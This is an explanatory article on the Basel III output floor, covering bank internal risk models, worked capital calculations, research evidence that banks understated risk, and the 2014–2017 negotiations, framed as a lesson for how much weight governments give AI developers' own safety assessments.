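# How banks defended their internal risk models against the Basel III output floor, and what this suggests about AI developers' self-assessment

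## What are internal models, and what does the output floor do?

The output floor is an international banking rule that limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using internal models, which are its own statistical models of risk. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel II agreement of 2004 let large banks use internal models, with their supervisor's approval, to help calculate how much capital they must hold. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that agrees global bank standards, added the floor in December 2017 as part of Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In its final form, the floor prevents a bank's measured risk from falling below 72.5 percent of the figure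 that the regulators' standard method would give.

Banks, above all in Europe, have fought the floor, and the dispute continues. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes a 2026 European Commission consultation that asked, among other things, whether to raise, refine or reduce the 72.5 percent figure. Much of the dispute is about arithmetic that is fairly simple once the terms are clear.

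### The capital ratio and its denominator

A bank funds its loans with capital and with debt such as customers' deposits. If it has lent €100, using €92 of deposits and €8 of capital, it can lose up to €8 and still repay its depositors in full. A bank that "holds more capital" borrows less for each euro it lends, rather than keeping more cash in a vault.

A bank's main capital requirements depend on how risky its assets are, while a separate rule, the leverage ratio, requires capital roughly in proportion to total assets. For the main requirements, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage, the risk weight, and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets (RWA). A €200,000 loan adds €60,000 to RWA if its risk weight is 30 percent and €200,000 if it is 100 percent. The capital ratio is capital divided by RWA. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, the current text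 of the global standard, sets the minimum ratio at 8 percent, and at least 4.5 percentage points of that must be common equity, the most loss-absorbing kind of capital. Further buffers apply on top of the minimum, including one of 2.5 percent of RWA for all banks.

A bank can therefore improve its ratio by adding capital or by shrinking RWA. It can shrink RWA by making safer loans, which is what regulators want, or by switching to a method that gives lower risk weights to the loans it already has.

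There are two such methods for credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. In the standardised approach, regulators write the risk weights into the rulebook. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* bases the weight of an ordinary home mortgage on the size of the loan relative to the value of the property: 20 percent if the loan is at most half the value, 30 percent if it is between 60 and 80 percent, and 70 percent if the borrower owes more than the home is worth. A large company without an external credit rating generally gets a weight of 100 percent. Most banks in the world use this approach. It is transparent but crude, because two households that borrow the same share of their home's value get the same weight even if one has a far steadier income.

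### What the bank estimates

The other method is the internal ratings-based approach, usually shortened to IRB. Here the bank's own data and models supply the main inputs. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) defines them as follows:

- Probability of default (PD) is the average percentage of borrowers in a given rating grade who default in the course of one year.
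- Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of the exposure that the bank might lose if the borrower defaults, after it has sold the collateral and recovered what it can.
- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount outstanding at that moment, including likely further drawings on unused credit lines.

The expected loss is the size of the loan multiplied by the probability of default and the loss given default. For a €200,000 mortgage with a default probability of 1 percent and a loss given default of 20 percent, the expected loss is €400 a year. Banks treat expected losses as a cost of doing business and cover them through interest rates and provisions. They hold capital to cover losses in years when these run well above average.

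How much a bank may estimate depends on which version of the IRB approach it uses. Under foundation IRB, it estimates only the default probability of its company borrowers and takes the other values from its supervisor. Under advanced IRB, it also estimates loss given default and exposure at default. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* has no foundation version for retail loans, including mortgages, so a bank that models its mortgages must estimate all three values itself.

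The phrase "internal model" can therefore mislead. In credit risk, which accounts for the bulk of most banks' capital requirements, the bank supplies only the estimates, and a formula written by the Basel Committee converts them into a capital requirement.

### A mortgage, worked through

The Committee built the formula around one very bad year. A bank should have enough capital to survive any year except one so severe that it comes, on average, once in a thousand years, which is the meaning of a 99.9 percent confidence level. For a mortgage that is not in default, the formula in the Basel Committee's note amounts to two steps. The first gives D, the default rate in the very bad year, and the second gives K, the capital requirement as a share of the exposure:

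D = N[ ( G(PD) + √R × G(0.999) ) / √(1 − R) ]

K = LGD × (D − PD)

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a point on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. R is the asset correlation, which measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move with the economy. The Committee fixed it at 0.15 for mortgages. The first line converts the bank's estimate of the default rate in an average year into the rate in the very bad year. The second line subtracts the average rate, because provisions should already cover expected losses, and multiplies by the loss given default to turn defaults into losses. The formula for company loans also includes an adjustment for maturity, which the mortgage formula omits.

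With R at 0.15, the two lines combine into

K = LGD × ( N[ 1.085 × G(PD) + 1.298 ] − PD )

and the risk weight is 12.5 times K, because 12.5 is the reciprocal of the 8 percent minimum ratio. Take the €200,000 mortgage again, with a loss given default of 20 percent, and let the bank's estimate of the default probability fall from 1 to 0.5 percent.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the very bad year | 11.0% | 6.7% |
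| The same, minus the average default rate | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| K, after multiplying by the 20% LGD | 2.01% | 1.25% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Capital for a €200,000 loan, at 8% | about €4,010 | about €2,490 |

The results agree with the illustrative risk weights that the Basel Committee published with Basel II. Its table shows 31.33 and 19.49 percent for a loss given default of 25 percent, which scale down to 25.1 and 15.6 percent for a loss given default of 20 percent.

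The borrower, house and loan are the same in both columns, but the bank needs 38 percent less capital because it lowered its estimate of the probability of default by half a percentage point. An outsider cannot easily tell which estimate is right. In a portfolio of 1,000 such loans, one implies ten defaults a year and the other five. Actual defaults vary with the economy, so a run of good years in the data can make the lower estimate look correct.

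Loss given default has an even more direct effect. K is proportional to it, so halving the estimate halves the risk weight. The bank is supposed to report the loss rate it would suffer in a downturn, when house prices have fallen. The Committee considered writing its own function to convert average loss rates into downturn ones, but left the estimate to the banks because their methods were still evolving.

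The Committee wrote in its 2005 explanatory note that banks have an incentive to minimise their capital, since this frees resources for profitable investment. It also gave the risk of errors in banks' own estimates as one reason for choosing such a high confidence level. The high level helps against honest errors but does little about the incentive, because a lower estimate reduces the requirement at any confidence level. Under the rulebook, a bank's plan for adopting the IRB approach must not be motivated by a desire to minimise its capital charge, but this is hard for a supervisor to check. Even the fixed part of the formula draws on banks' estimates, since the Committee derived the correlations for retail loans partly by working backwards from large banks' internal capital figures, alongside supervisors' records of past losses.

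Banks value permission to use internal models highly because it can reduce the capital they need. Under the standardised approach, a mortgage for between 60 and 80 percent of the property's value has a risk weight of 30 percent. A bank with an approved model that estimates a 0.5 percent probability of default needs about half as much capital for the same loan. This gives banks an incentive to understate risk, but it does not prove that they did.

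### How the floor works

With the output floor, a bank calculates its RWA twice. The first calculation uses whatever methods its supervisor has approved, internal models included. The second uses only the standardised approaches. The figure that counts is

RWA = the higher of (modelled RWA) and (72.5% × standardised RWA)

Article 92 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation contains the same formula, but the percentage is still rising each year towards 72.5%.

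Suppose a bank owned only mortgages like the one above, each with a standardised weight of 30 percent. Ignoring its other risks, the floor would be 21.75 percent. If the bank estimated the default probability at 1 percent, its modelled weight of 25.1 percent would be above the floor, so the floor would have no effect. If it estimated the probability at 0.5 percent, the floor would raise its weight from 15.6 to 21.75 percent. Lowering the estimate from 1 to 0.5 percent would still save the bank some capital, but only about a third as much as without the floor, and lowering it further would save nothing more.

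The Basel Committee illustrates the rule with a more typical bank, which models some of its assets and not others.

| | Standardised RWA | RWA before the floor | Reduction from modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, asset class A | 80 | 45 | 44% |
| Credit risk, asset class B | 32 | 5 | 84% |
| Credit risk, asset class C | 12 | 12 | none (no model) |
| Operational risk | 12 | 12 | none (no model) |
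| Market risk | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Whole bank | 140 | 76 | 46% |

Market risk is the risk of losses from changes in market prices. Operational risk is the risk of losses, including fines, from failures of people, processes and systems. The floor is 72.5 percent of the standardised figure of 140, or 101.5. Since this exceeds the 76 the bank calculated using its internal models, the bank must use 101.5.

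Arnal and Lannoo calculate how much capital the bank in the example would need. At a minimum ratio of 8 percent, it would need 6.08 with its models alone and 8.12 with the floor, about a third more. Without any models it would need 11.2. If the bank has capital of 10, its ratio is 13.2 percent on the modelled figure and 9.9 percent on the floored one. On the fully standardised figure it would be 7.1 percent, below the legal minimum. The bank's capital and loans are the same in all three cases, so a capital ratio means little to an investor who does not know how the bank calculated the denominator.

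The 72.5 percent is a share of the standardised RWA, so it does not require a bank to hold capital equal to 72.5 percent of its assets. Banks may still use models, but *Finalising Basel III* (2017), the Basel Committee's summary of the reforms, explains that the floor limits the benefit from them to 27.5 percent. The bank in the example had used its models to bring RWA 46 percent below the standardised figure, and it keeps rather more than half of that reduction. The floor would not change the total for a bank whose models produce, say, 110 against a standardised 140, though the bank would still have to do the second calculation.

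The floor applies only to the total, so a bank's models can still produce very low figures for a single asset class. In asset class B, the bank's models give 5 where the standardised approach gives 32, a reduction of 84 percent. If the Committee had applied the 72.5 percent to each line of the table separately, the bank's total would have been 108.1 instead of 101.5. The difference comes from the assets that the bank does not model. A line-by-line floor would count them at their full standardised weight, but the actual floor counts them at only 72.5 percent of it, which leaves room for aggressive modelling elsewhere. The floor can therefore affect two banks with the same modelled mortgages differently, depending on what else they own.

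The Committee says the floor is meant to reduce excessive variation in RWA and make capital ratios easier to compare. The calculation is the same whether a bank's modelled figure is low because its estimates are too optimistic or because its loans are very safe. Much of the banks' case against the floor is based on this.

### Why regulators allowed models, and who writes the rules

Regulators granted the permission in 2004 because a bank with good data may be able to measure its risks better than a table of fixed weights can, so that a safe mortgage book needs less capital than a risky one. They also hoped that banks would build better systems for measuring and controlling risk if those systems helped set their capital requirements. Lower capital was an intended incentive from the start. In the Basel II text, the Basel Committee aimed to keep the overall level of capital broadly unchanged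 "while also providing incentives to adopt the more advanced risk-sensitive approaches".

The Committee negotiates standards among its members but cannot bind any bank. Its standards are approved by the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which sits above it. American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital 'floor' for remaining Basel rules* (2017) reports that this group, under Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, concluded the agreement on the floor after almost two years of often tense talks. Each government or regulator then has to write the standard into its own rules. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that in the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency do this by regulation, and Congress occasionally changes details. The European Union does it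 by legislation, most recently the CRR3 regulation, which has applied the final Basel III rules since January 2025. Supervisors then decide whether each bank may use a given model.

A bank that dislikes a standard can thus contest it in Basel and again in its own country. But the standards are minimums, so a country that allows no internal models still complies with them. Governments that let banks model their own risks do so by choice, and they can withdraw that permission without breaching the Basel agreement.

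Companies that develop advanced AI also assess the dangers of their own products, and governments have to decide how much legal weight to give those assessments. Banking offers a long, well-documented case in which regulators gave legal weight to firms' own risk assessments, came to distrust some of the results, and then tried to reduce that weight.

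## How much of the difference between banks' risk weights was unjustified?

Banks with different customers should have different risk weights. If one bank's average risk weight is 15 percent and another's is 45 percent, both may have measured correctly. To show that part of such a gap is unjustified, a researcher has to hold risk constant, but nobody can observe risk directly. Whether a single loan defaults does not show whether its default probability was 0.5 percent.

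Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. They adjust banks' average risk weights for the kinds of assets the banks own, ask many banks to rate the same borrowers, or compare estimates with the defaults that followed. To study motive, economists also check whether estimates are lower where a low estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold. These methods measure different things, so some results that look contradictory are compatible.

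### Adjusting for what banks own

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) used supervisors' data on more than 100 major banks, as of June 2012. For 67 of them, the Committee could compare Basel II with Basel I, the 1988 agreement that gave each broad type of asset a fixed weight. The banks' average risk weights for credit ranged from 11 to 62 percent under Basel II and from 22 to 64 percent under Basel I. Banks could not model their own weights under Basel I, so most of the spread under it came from differences in what they owned. A bank that held mostly government bonds, for example, had a lower average than one that held mostly company loans. Basel II widened the relative spread by about 40 percent, but the banks with high averages under Basel I mostly had high averages under Basel II too.

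To estimate the effect of asset mix, the Committee recalculated each bank's average risk weight using the industry's average weight for each of nine asset classes, so the results could differ only because the banks held different mixes. The correlation between the recalculated and actual averages was a little over 0.6, and in a companion calculation, mix accounted for about half of the variation. The other half arose within asset classes, where one bank might lend to safer companies than another or merely estimate lower risk. The Committee tentatively attributed about half of this remainder to real differences in risk and the rest to banks' or supervisors' practices. It apparently added the half due to mix and the quarter due to real risk within asset classes to conclude that "up to three quarters" of the variation reflected differences in risk.

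The figure is less certain than it sounds, because it is an upper limit and half of the reasoning behind it depends on a tentative split. A correlation of 0.6 also accounts for only 36 percent of the variance by the usual statistical measure. When the Committee summarised this work three years later, it wrote only that asset mix explained more than half of the variation.

Part of the remaining quarter came from the choices of national supervisors rather than banks, which the Basel Committee counted among the "practice-based" causes. Old capital floors that some countries still applied accounted for about 3 percent of the total variation, and banks' use of the standardised approach for part of their loans accounted for another 5 percent. The Committee also thought some diversity in methods was desirable, since banks that all measure risk in the same way may all react in the same way. The "practice-based"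 share therefore overstates how much of the variation was unjustified.

For company loans, the average risk weight was 45 percent at banks on advanced IRB and 56 percent at banks on foundation IRB. Much of the gap came from loss given default, which averaged 33 percent at the advanced IRB banks, where it was their own estimate, and 40 percent at the foundation IRB banks. The advanced IRB banks may have had better collateral, better data or more optimistic estimates, and averages alone cannot separate these explanations.

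### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

The Committee therefore also ran a more direct test. It sent 32 large banking groups from 13 jurisdictions a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each group reported the default probability it assigned to each listed borrower it had exposure to. Groups on advanced IRB also reported their estimate of loss given default, in most cases for an ordinary unsecured loan. Since the borrowers were the same, any differences had to come largely from the banks' methods or their supervisors.

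The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were, especially about losses after a default. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. For the same bond, a bank that estimates a 45 percent loss needs three times as much capital as one that estimates 15 percent. When the Committee replaced each bank's loss estimate with the median, the spread in risk weights fell by about 70 percent for governments, 45 percent for banks and a third for companies.

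To estimate the effect on each bank's overall capital ratio, the Committee assumed that every bank had a ratio of 10 percent. It then replaced the bank's own risk weights for these types of borrower with the group's median and kept its capital the same. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio moved by less than one percentage point. The largest fall was 2.2 points, nearly as large as the 2.5 percent buffer that Basel III adds to the minimum, and the largest rise was 1.8 points.

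Of the ten banks that moved by more than a point, only two moved down. The other eight had been more cautious than the median bank. The exercise measures each bank against the median, so it would miss optimism that all the banks shared.

The size of the effect also depends on assumptions. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2016) recalculated it using the actual distribution of banks' loans across risk levels. The extremes shrank to between 1 and 1.5 points, and most banks were within half a point. But both calculations assume that the banks' other lending, including mortgages, shows no such differences. When the Committee assumed in 2013 that the same deviations applied to all of a bank's lending, the effect was much larger. Neither assumption is safe, because the companies on the list represented, on average, less than a tenth of the participants'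 corporate exposures.

Honest banks could disagree this much because large companies and governments rarely default. Suppose a bank lends to 100 companies whose true default probability is 0.1 percent a year. If defaults are independent, the chance that it sees none in ten years is 37 percent. If the true probability is half as high, the chance is 61 percent. Ten years without a default is therefore weak evidence about which probability is right, although the choice has a large effect on capital. Committee staff who visited 12 of the banks found that several outliers had applied data on mid-sized firms to very large ones, or had filled gaps in their loss data with expert judgement.

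### Why mortgage weights ranged from 5 to 80 percent

Mortgages and small-business loans default often enough to give banks far more data. They are also local, so the Committee could not ask 35 banks to assess the same borrowers. Its 2016 study instead compared each bank's estimates with outcomes, dividing the actual default rate by the predicted one and doing the same for losses. A default ratio above 1 means more borrowers defaulted than the bank predicted.

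The study is best known for finding that average risk weights on mortgages ranged from 5 to 80 percent among 29 banks at the end of 2013. Arnal and Lannoo cite this range in their defence of the floor, while accepting that part of it reflects real differences between portfolios. The middle half of the banks lay between 14 and 31 percent, so the extremes come from a few unusual banks.

Even the highest and lowest risk weights could be correct. Under the mortgage formula from the previous section, a bank gets a risk weight of 5.4 percent if 0.3 percent of its borrowers default each year and it loses 10 percent of each defaulted loan. With a default rate of 2 percent and a loss of 40 percent, the risk weight is 78 percent. Both sets of numbers are possible. The Basel Committee treated a mortgage default rate of 1.7 percent as a sign of stress, and eight of the 36 banks with mortgage data had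 been through at least one year that bad. In some countries, banks' actual losses on defaulted mortgages were well below 10 percent. Foreclosure law alone makes a large difference, because a lender that can sell the house within months recovers more than one that waits years in court. The Committee defined differences caused by bankruptcy law as differences in risk.

The comparison with outcomes was fairly favorable to the banks. Averaged across banks, the ratio of actual to predicted defaults was between 0.87 and 0.97, depending on the type of loan. About two thirds of the banks had predicted more defaults than occurred. Losses after default were further below the estimates, as they should be, because banks must estimate losses for a downturn and many supplied data only from better years.

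Individual banks varied far more than the average suggests. At some, defaults were less than half the predicted rate, and at others they were more than one and a half times that rate. The Committee again converted the differences into capital ratios, and again most banks were within one percentage point of 10 percent, while the most extreme were 2 to 3 points away. Many of the outliers had just been through a housing or business slump, which would push defaults above the long-run average even if the bank had estimated that average perfectly. Once the Committee allowed for country and year, most banks' ratios no longer differed significantly from one another. It concluded that it could not determine whether the variation was warranted. Few of the banks had supplied more than five years of data, and five years is less than a full business cycle.

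The study did find differences in method that have nothing to do with borrowers. Basel rules require the default probability to reflect a long-run average, but banks interpreted this differently. Some used the last five years, some the last complete economic cycle, and some the higher of past experience and a forecast for a stressed year. Suppose that 0.4 percent of mortgages default in six years out of seven and 2 percent in the seventh. The full-cycle average is 0.63 percent, but a bank that uses only five good years gets 0.4 percent. With a loss given default of 20 percent, the risk weights are 18.3 and 13.3 percent respectively, so using the shorter period cuts the capital requirement by more than a quarter.

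A clearer fault was in how some banks treated unused credit lines. They assumed that customers would draw nothing more on large parts of these lines before defaulting, and the Basel Committee found no empirical support for this. The Committee also cites work from 2013–14 by the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that helps to harmonise bank supervision. The agency found that retail products differed widely between countries and that banks did not use a common set of risk factors to model them. This supports the banks' argument that their risks differed, but weakens any argument that their risk weights were comparable.

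### The same German firm, with and without a capital charge

None of this shows why a given estimate is low. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used records from Germany's central bank to test banks' motives. German supervisors began to approve internal models in 2007, one loan portfolio at a time. So for several years, a bank's own estimates of default probability could determine the capital requirement for some of its company loans, while the estimates it reported for others had no effect on capital.

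The economists looked at firms that borrowed from two such banks at once. Each firm's loan was in an approved portfolio at one bank and in a portfolio still awaiting approval at the other, but both banks had to estimate the firm's default probability. The estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower in the approved portfolios, where they counted toward capital requirements. The gap remained after they allowed for differences between banks in each year. At the median default probability of 0.38 percent, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

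A low estimate could still be accurate, so the paper compared the estimates with defaults between 2008 and 2012. Under the approved models, banks had predicted on average that 1.8 percent of borrowers would default in a year. Between 2.1 and 3.0 percent did, and defaults exceeded predictions every year, including during the economic recovery. For loans whose models were still awaiting approval, the same group of 45 banks had predicted that 2.6 percent would default, and between 1.9 and 2.6 percent did.

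The gap was widest among borrowers that banks rated safest. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under approved models into four equal groups by reported default probability, then calculated how much capital the unsecured part of each would have needed if banks had used actual default rates.

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of predicted | Capital per €100, as reported | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
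|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across all four groups, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 percent more than they held against these exposures. Random error could explain part of the pattern, since sorting loans by estimate puts the mistakenly low estimates in the lowest group. But sorting also puts the mistakenly high estimates in the highest group, and defaults exceeded predictions even there. The total is a rough calculation for one country's larger company loans, over five years that included a severe recession, so it is not a reliable guide to all bank lending.

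Banks do not seem to have marked down the risk of their existing loans, since a borrower's risk estimate did not change significantly when its loan moved to an approved model. The problem was with new lending, where loans made in the year after the reform defaulted more, relative to the estimates, than loans made in the year before. There was no such difference for loans whose models were still awaiting approval.

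The concentration in new loans fits a more innocent explanation that Behn and colleagues discuss, the winner's curse. When several banks compete for a borrower, the bank whose model rates the borrower as safest can offer the best terms and will tend to win the loan. Its portfolio then fills with firms whose risk its model underestimates, even if nobody has deliberately lowered an estimate.

Honest error explains the interest rates less well. A bank that believed a borrower was safe would charge it less, yet these banks charged more on loans under approved models, an average of 8.8 percent against 7.9 percent on other loans. The difference also appeared between loans to the same firm in the same year. The banks apparently priced in risk that their reported estimates left out. However, the researchers had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and firms' accounts, and could do so for only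 a small part of the sample. They also do not rule out that the winner's curse played some role.

### Banks that were short of capital

If banks understate risk to reduce their capital requirements, those with the least spare capital should do it most. Among the German loans under approved models, banks with lower capital ratios did report lower default probabilities for the same firm in the same year. In the group of banks with the highest capital ratios, defaults did not exceed the estimates.

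Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found the same link in American data. They studied nearly 15,000 syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower, from 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's default estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median, while another's averaged 69 percent above it. On average, default estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower at a bank whose Tier 1 ratio, a standard measure of capital, was one percentage point lower.

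Plosser and Santos looked at changes within each bank, because a cautious bank might hold more capital and also report higher risks without considering the regulator. A bank's risk estimates fell relative to its peers' when its capital ratio fell, which a fixed attitude to risk cannot explain. The link was stronger for private companies, where there is less public information and banks have more room for judgement. As in Germany, the estimates of weakly capitalised banks were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged.

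Plosser and Santos found that estimates of default probability differed by up to one percentage point between banks with low and high capital, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by a third. Slides on the same research, also titled *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, put the possible reduction at up to 20 percent. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital requirements. Plosser and Santos argue that these banks already had reason to develop favourable models, but the incentive was weaker than in Germany.

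The German and American papers also differ on whether banks' estimates are further off for safe loans or risky ones, and both present their result as evidence of motive. The formula for risk weights is steep at low default probabilities and flattens out at higher ones. Behn and colleagues reasoned that a bank gains most from understating risk on its safest loans, and found the largest understatement there. Plosser and Santos reasoned that a bank has to cut its estimate further on a risky loan to save the same amount of capital, and found larger deviations on risky loans. Part of the conflict may arise because one paper measured in multiples and the other in percentage points. But if either pattern would have counted as support, neither is a strong test of motive. The link with banks' own capital ratios is better evidence, because only one direction of that link would fit the motive.

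Banks' trading models can also be checked against results. They produce a "value at risk", a daily loss that the bank should rarely exceed, so an outsider can count how often it does. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng used such counts to study whether banks underreport their trading risk. Behn and colleagues cite this study as one of three that confirm their own finding in other settings.

Other research suggests that the disagreement among lenders was not all self-serving. Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large American banks and found that default estimates differed a good deal, but only a few banks were systematically above or below the median. Many more differed systematically on loss given default, which significantly affected required capital. Plosser and Santos, however, found no relation between a bank's estimates of loss given default and its capital ratio, so the estimate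 on which banks differ most consistently is not the one that tracks their need for capital. Some of the difference in loss estimates may reflect banks' different experience in recovering bad debts. *Banking on Disagreement*, an undated paper on syndicated loans by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes disagreement about default risk partly to incentives, but also to differences in models and in lenders' private information about the borrower.

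### Size and intent

The average bank in the Committee's retail study slightly overpredicted defaults, while the German banks underpredicted them badly. Both results can be right, because a bank with hundreds of thousands of mortgages sees defaults every month that its supervisor can check the estimates against, whereas a bank with a few hundred large company loans may go years without one. Low estimates seem to be most common where outsiders are least able to check them. The German banks' underprediction was worst for the borrowers they considered safest, and smaller for the very few firms with a public credit rating. In the American data, the link with capital was stronger for private companies.

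There is no single figure for the unjustified share. By the Committee's estimate, at least a quarter of the variation in average risk weights did not come from differences in risk, and supervisors caused some of that. For most large banks, the effect on a 10 percent capital ratio was probably less than one percentage point in either direction, though for a few it was two or more. These estimates measure only differences between banks. If banks all underestimated risk, as the German banks did for company loans, the capital shortfall could be much larger than those differences suggest. All these measurements use data from 2013 or earlier, but Arnal and Lannoo write that material variability persisted after the European Central Bank finished a large review of banks' models in 2021.

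There is good evidence that capital requirements influenced banks' risk estimates. Two teams using different data found that banks with less capital reported lower default estimates than other banks did for the same borrowers at the same time. In both countries, interest rates matched the reported risks poorly where banks had the strongest incentive to report low risk. This does not show that banks deliberately falsified their estimates. Behn and colleagues write that their paper is "not about explicit manipulation, outright fraud". They think it more likely that banks left unfavourable soft information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a firm's management, out of the inputs to models that supervisors had already approved. Supervisors had little chance of noticing, because they checked hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates on individual loans.

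## What limits did regulators propose, and what was left by December 2017?

The 72.5 percent floor replaced an older one. When banks began to use Basel II models in 2007, regulators feared that capital requirements would fall too far and too quickly, so they set temporary limits based on Basel I. According to Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, a bank using models had to hold at least 95 percent of its Basel I requirement in 2007, 90 percent in 2008 and 80 percent in 2009. The floor was due to expire at the end of 2009, but in July of that year the Basel Committee extended it with no end date.

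The old floor then lost force, although nobody abolished it. The Basel Committee's *High-level summary of Basel III reforms* (2017) attributes its uneven use to differences in how countries interpreted the requirement and to the need to keep calculating capital under Basel I, which many banks and countries had stopped doing. At the end of 2015 the floor was still the tightest capital requirement for about a fifth of the 71 large banks in the Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2017), the impact study that accompanied the final agreement.

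### The proposals of 2014 and 2016

The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Capital floors* (December 2014) proposed a replacement floor based on the standardised approaches, which the Committee was rewriting at the same time. The new floor would guard against errors in banks' models, make capital ratios easier to compare and stop capital across the banking system from falling below a certain level. The Committee did not yet set the percentage, but asked for comments on the design. Its questions included how to treat provisions for bad loans, which standardised approach to use and the "scope of aggregation", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BCBS consults on capital floors* (2015).

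A bank's capital requirement depends partly on whether the floor applies to its total RWA or to separate parts of it. The Committee's example bank from the first section has modelled RWA of 76 and standardised RWA of 140. A 72.5 percent floor would raise its RWA to 101.5 if applied to the total, 104.8 if applied separately to credit, market and operational risk, and 108.1 if applied line by line.

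The Committee planned to publish the final standard, including the percentage, by the end of 2015, but it widened the project instead. In March 2016 it proposed to withdraw internal models for some kinds of loan, set minimum values for the estimates in the remaining models, and prescribe more closely how banks should make those estimates. In its press release, the Basel Committee (2016) argued that for some exposures, such as loans to financial institutions, banks could not estimate the inputs reliably enough. This was the problem of rare defaults described in the previous section.

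Management Solutions' *Consultative Document on reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016), a consultancy's summary, describes the proposed limits. Loans to banks, insurers and other financial institutions would move to the standardised approach, as would shareholdings and loans to companies in groups with more than €50 billion of assets. Banks could use foundation IRB for loans to other companies in groups with annual revenue above €200 million. Advanced IRB would remain only for companies below that threshold.

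The Committee also wanted to stop banks from using their own estimates for specialised lending. This is lending for a single project or asset, such as a power station or a ship, which the borrower repays from the income the project or asset earns. Banks would have to use either the standardised approach or "slotting", in which they sort loans into a few categories with fixed risk weights.

For the loans that banks could still model, the proposed input floors were low. The minimum default probability was 0.05 percent for companies and mortgages, and the minimum loss given default was 10 percent for mortgages and 25 percent for unsecured company loans. A mortgage at both minimums would have a risk weight of about 1.4 percent under the Committee's formula, while the lowest mortgage weight in the standardised approach is 20 percent. Even a bank near the bottom of the 5 to 80 percent range in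 the previous section could have met these floors.

Higher floors had drawbacks. Management Solutions reports that the Committee considered the effect on countries where particular types of loan really do default less or lose less, and whether banks would respond by making riskier loans. A floor makes a very safe loan require as much capital as a somewhat riskier one, which earns more interest. If the floors pushed risk weights well above the standardised ones, banks might also give up modelling and the risk management that goes with it.

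As the previous section described, some banks calculated a "long-run" default rate from a handful of good years. To address this, the proposed estimation rules would have required downturn years to make up at least a tenth of the average. If 0.4 percent of mortgages default in a normal year and 2 percent in a bad one, a bank would have to report an average of at least 0.56 percent.

The Committee had not yet settled the output floor. It was considering either a single floor of between 60 and 90 percent of the standardised total or separate floors for parts of a bank's business. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, an opinion piece, mentions the same two percentages. A Reuters Breakingviews column later said Basel had first proposed a floor "as high as 90 percent", but this was only the top of the range. For the example bank, a 60 percent floor would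 raise RWA from 76 to 84, and a 90 percent floor would raise it to 126.

People disagreed about how radical the proposals were. Stefan Ingves, the Committee's chairman and governor of Sweden's central bank, said the measures "largely retain the use of internal models". GlobalCapital's columnist thought the Committee wanted to get rid of models, and objected that national supervisors could already reject any model they did not believe. The law firm Debevoise, in *Basel Committee Proposes Constraints on Use of Internal Model Approaches* (2016), expected banks outside the United States to bear a large share of the burden. Dozens of banks and trade associations sent comments.

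From the start, the Basel Committee aimed not to significantly increase overall capital requirements, as it stated in *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016). But an effective floor must raise requirements for the banks with the lowest modelled figures, so the Committee had to lower requirements elsewhere to keep the total roughly constant.

### From Santiago to Frankfurt

The Committee had set itself a new deadline of the end of 2016. After it met in Santiago, Chile, in November, Ingves said he expected "an aggregate output floor" to be part of the package. William Coen, the Committee's secretary-general, confirmed that it would choose one floor on the total rather than separate floors for specific risks, as Risk.net reported in *Basel opts for aggregate bank capital output floor*. This was the most lenient for banks of the designs under discussion since 2014.

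European officials still opposed any floor. Andreas Dombret, a board member of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called preventing one a priority for Germany, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Treasury & Risk. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's financial services chief, had also said that capital floors should be scrapped. The United States had long distrusted banks' models, while Europe and Japan insisted the models were often more accurate than standard weights. Dombret and others said they wanted a global agreement but might walk away if it did not meet their main demands. Jens Weidmann, the Bundesbank's president, hoped to finish the talks by early January.

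The negotiators missed that date too. When they met in Luleå, Sweden, in June 2017, they were arguing mainly about how high to set the floor. Fontana's *Finalisation of Basel III regulations, Europe and America still differ* describes a draft with a floor of 70 to 75 percent, phased in between 2021 and 2025. The Americans would not go below 75 percent, while the Europeans wanted 70 percent along with other concessions, some of which Japan reportedly welcomed.

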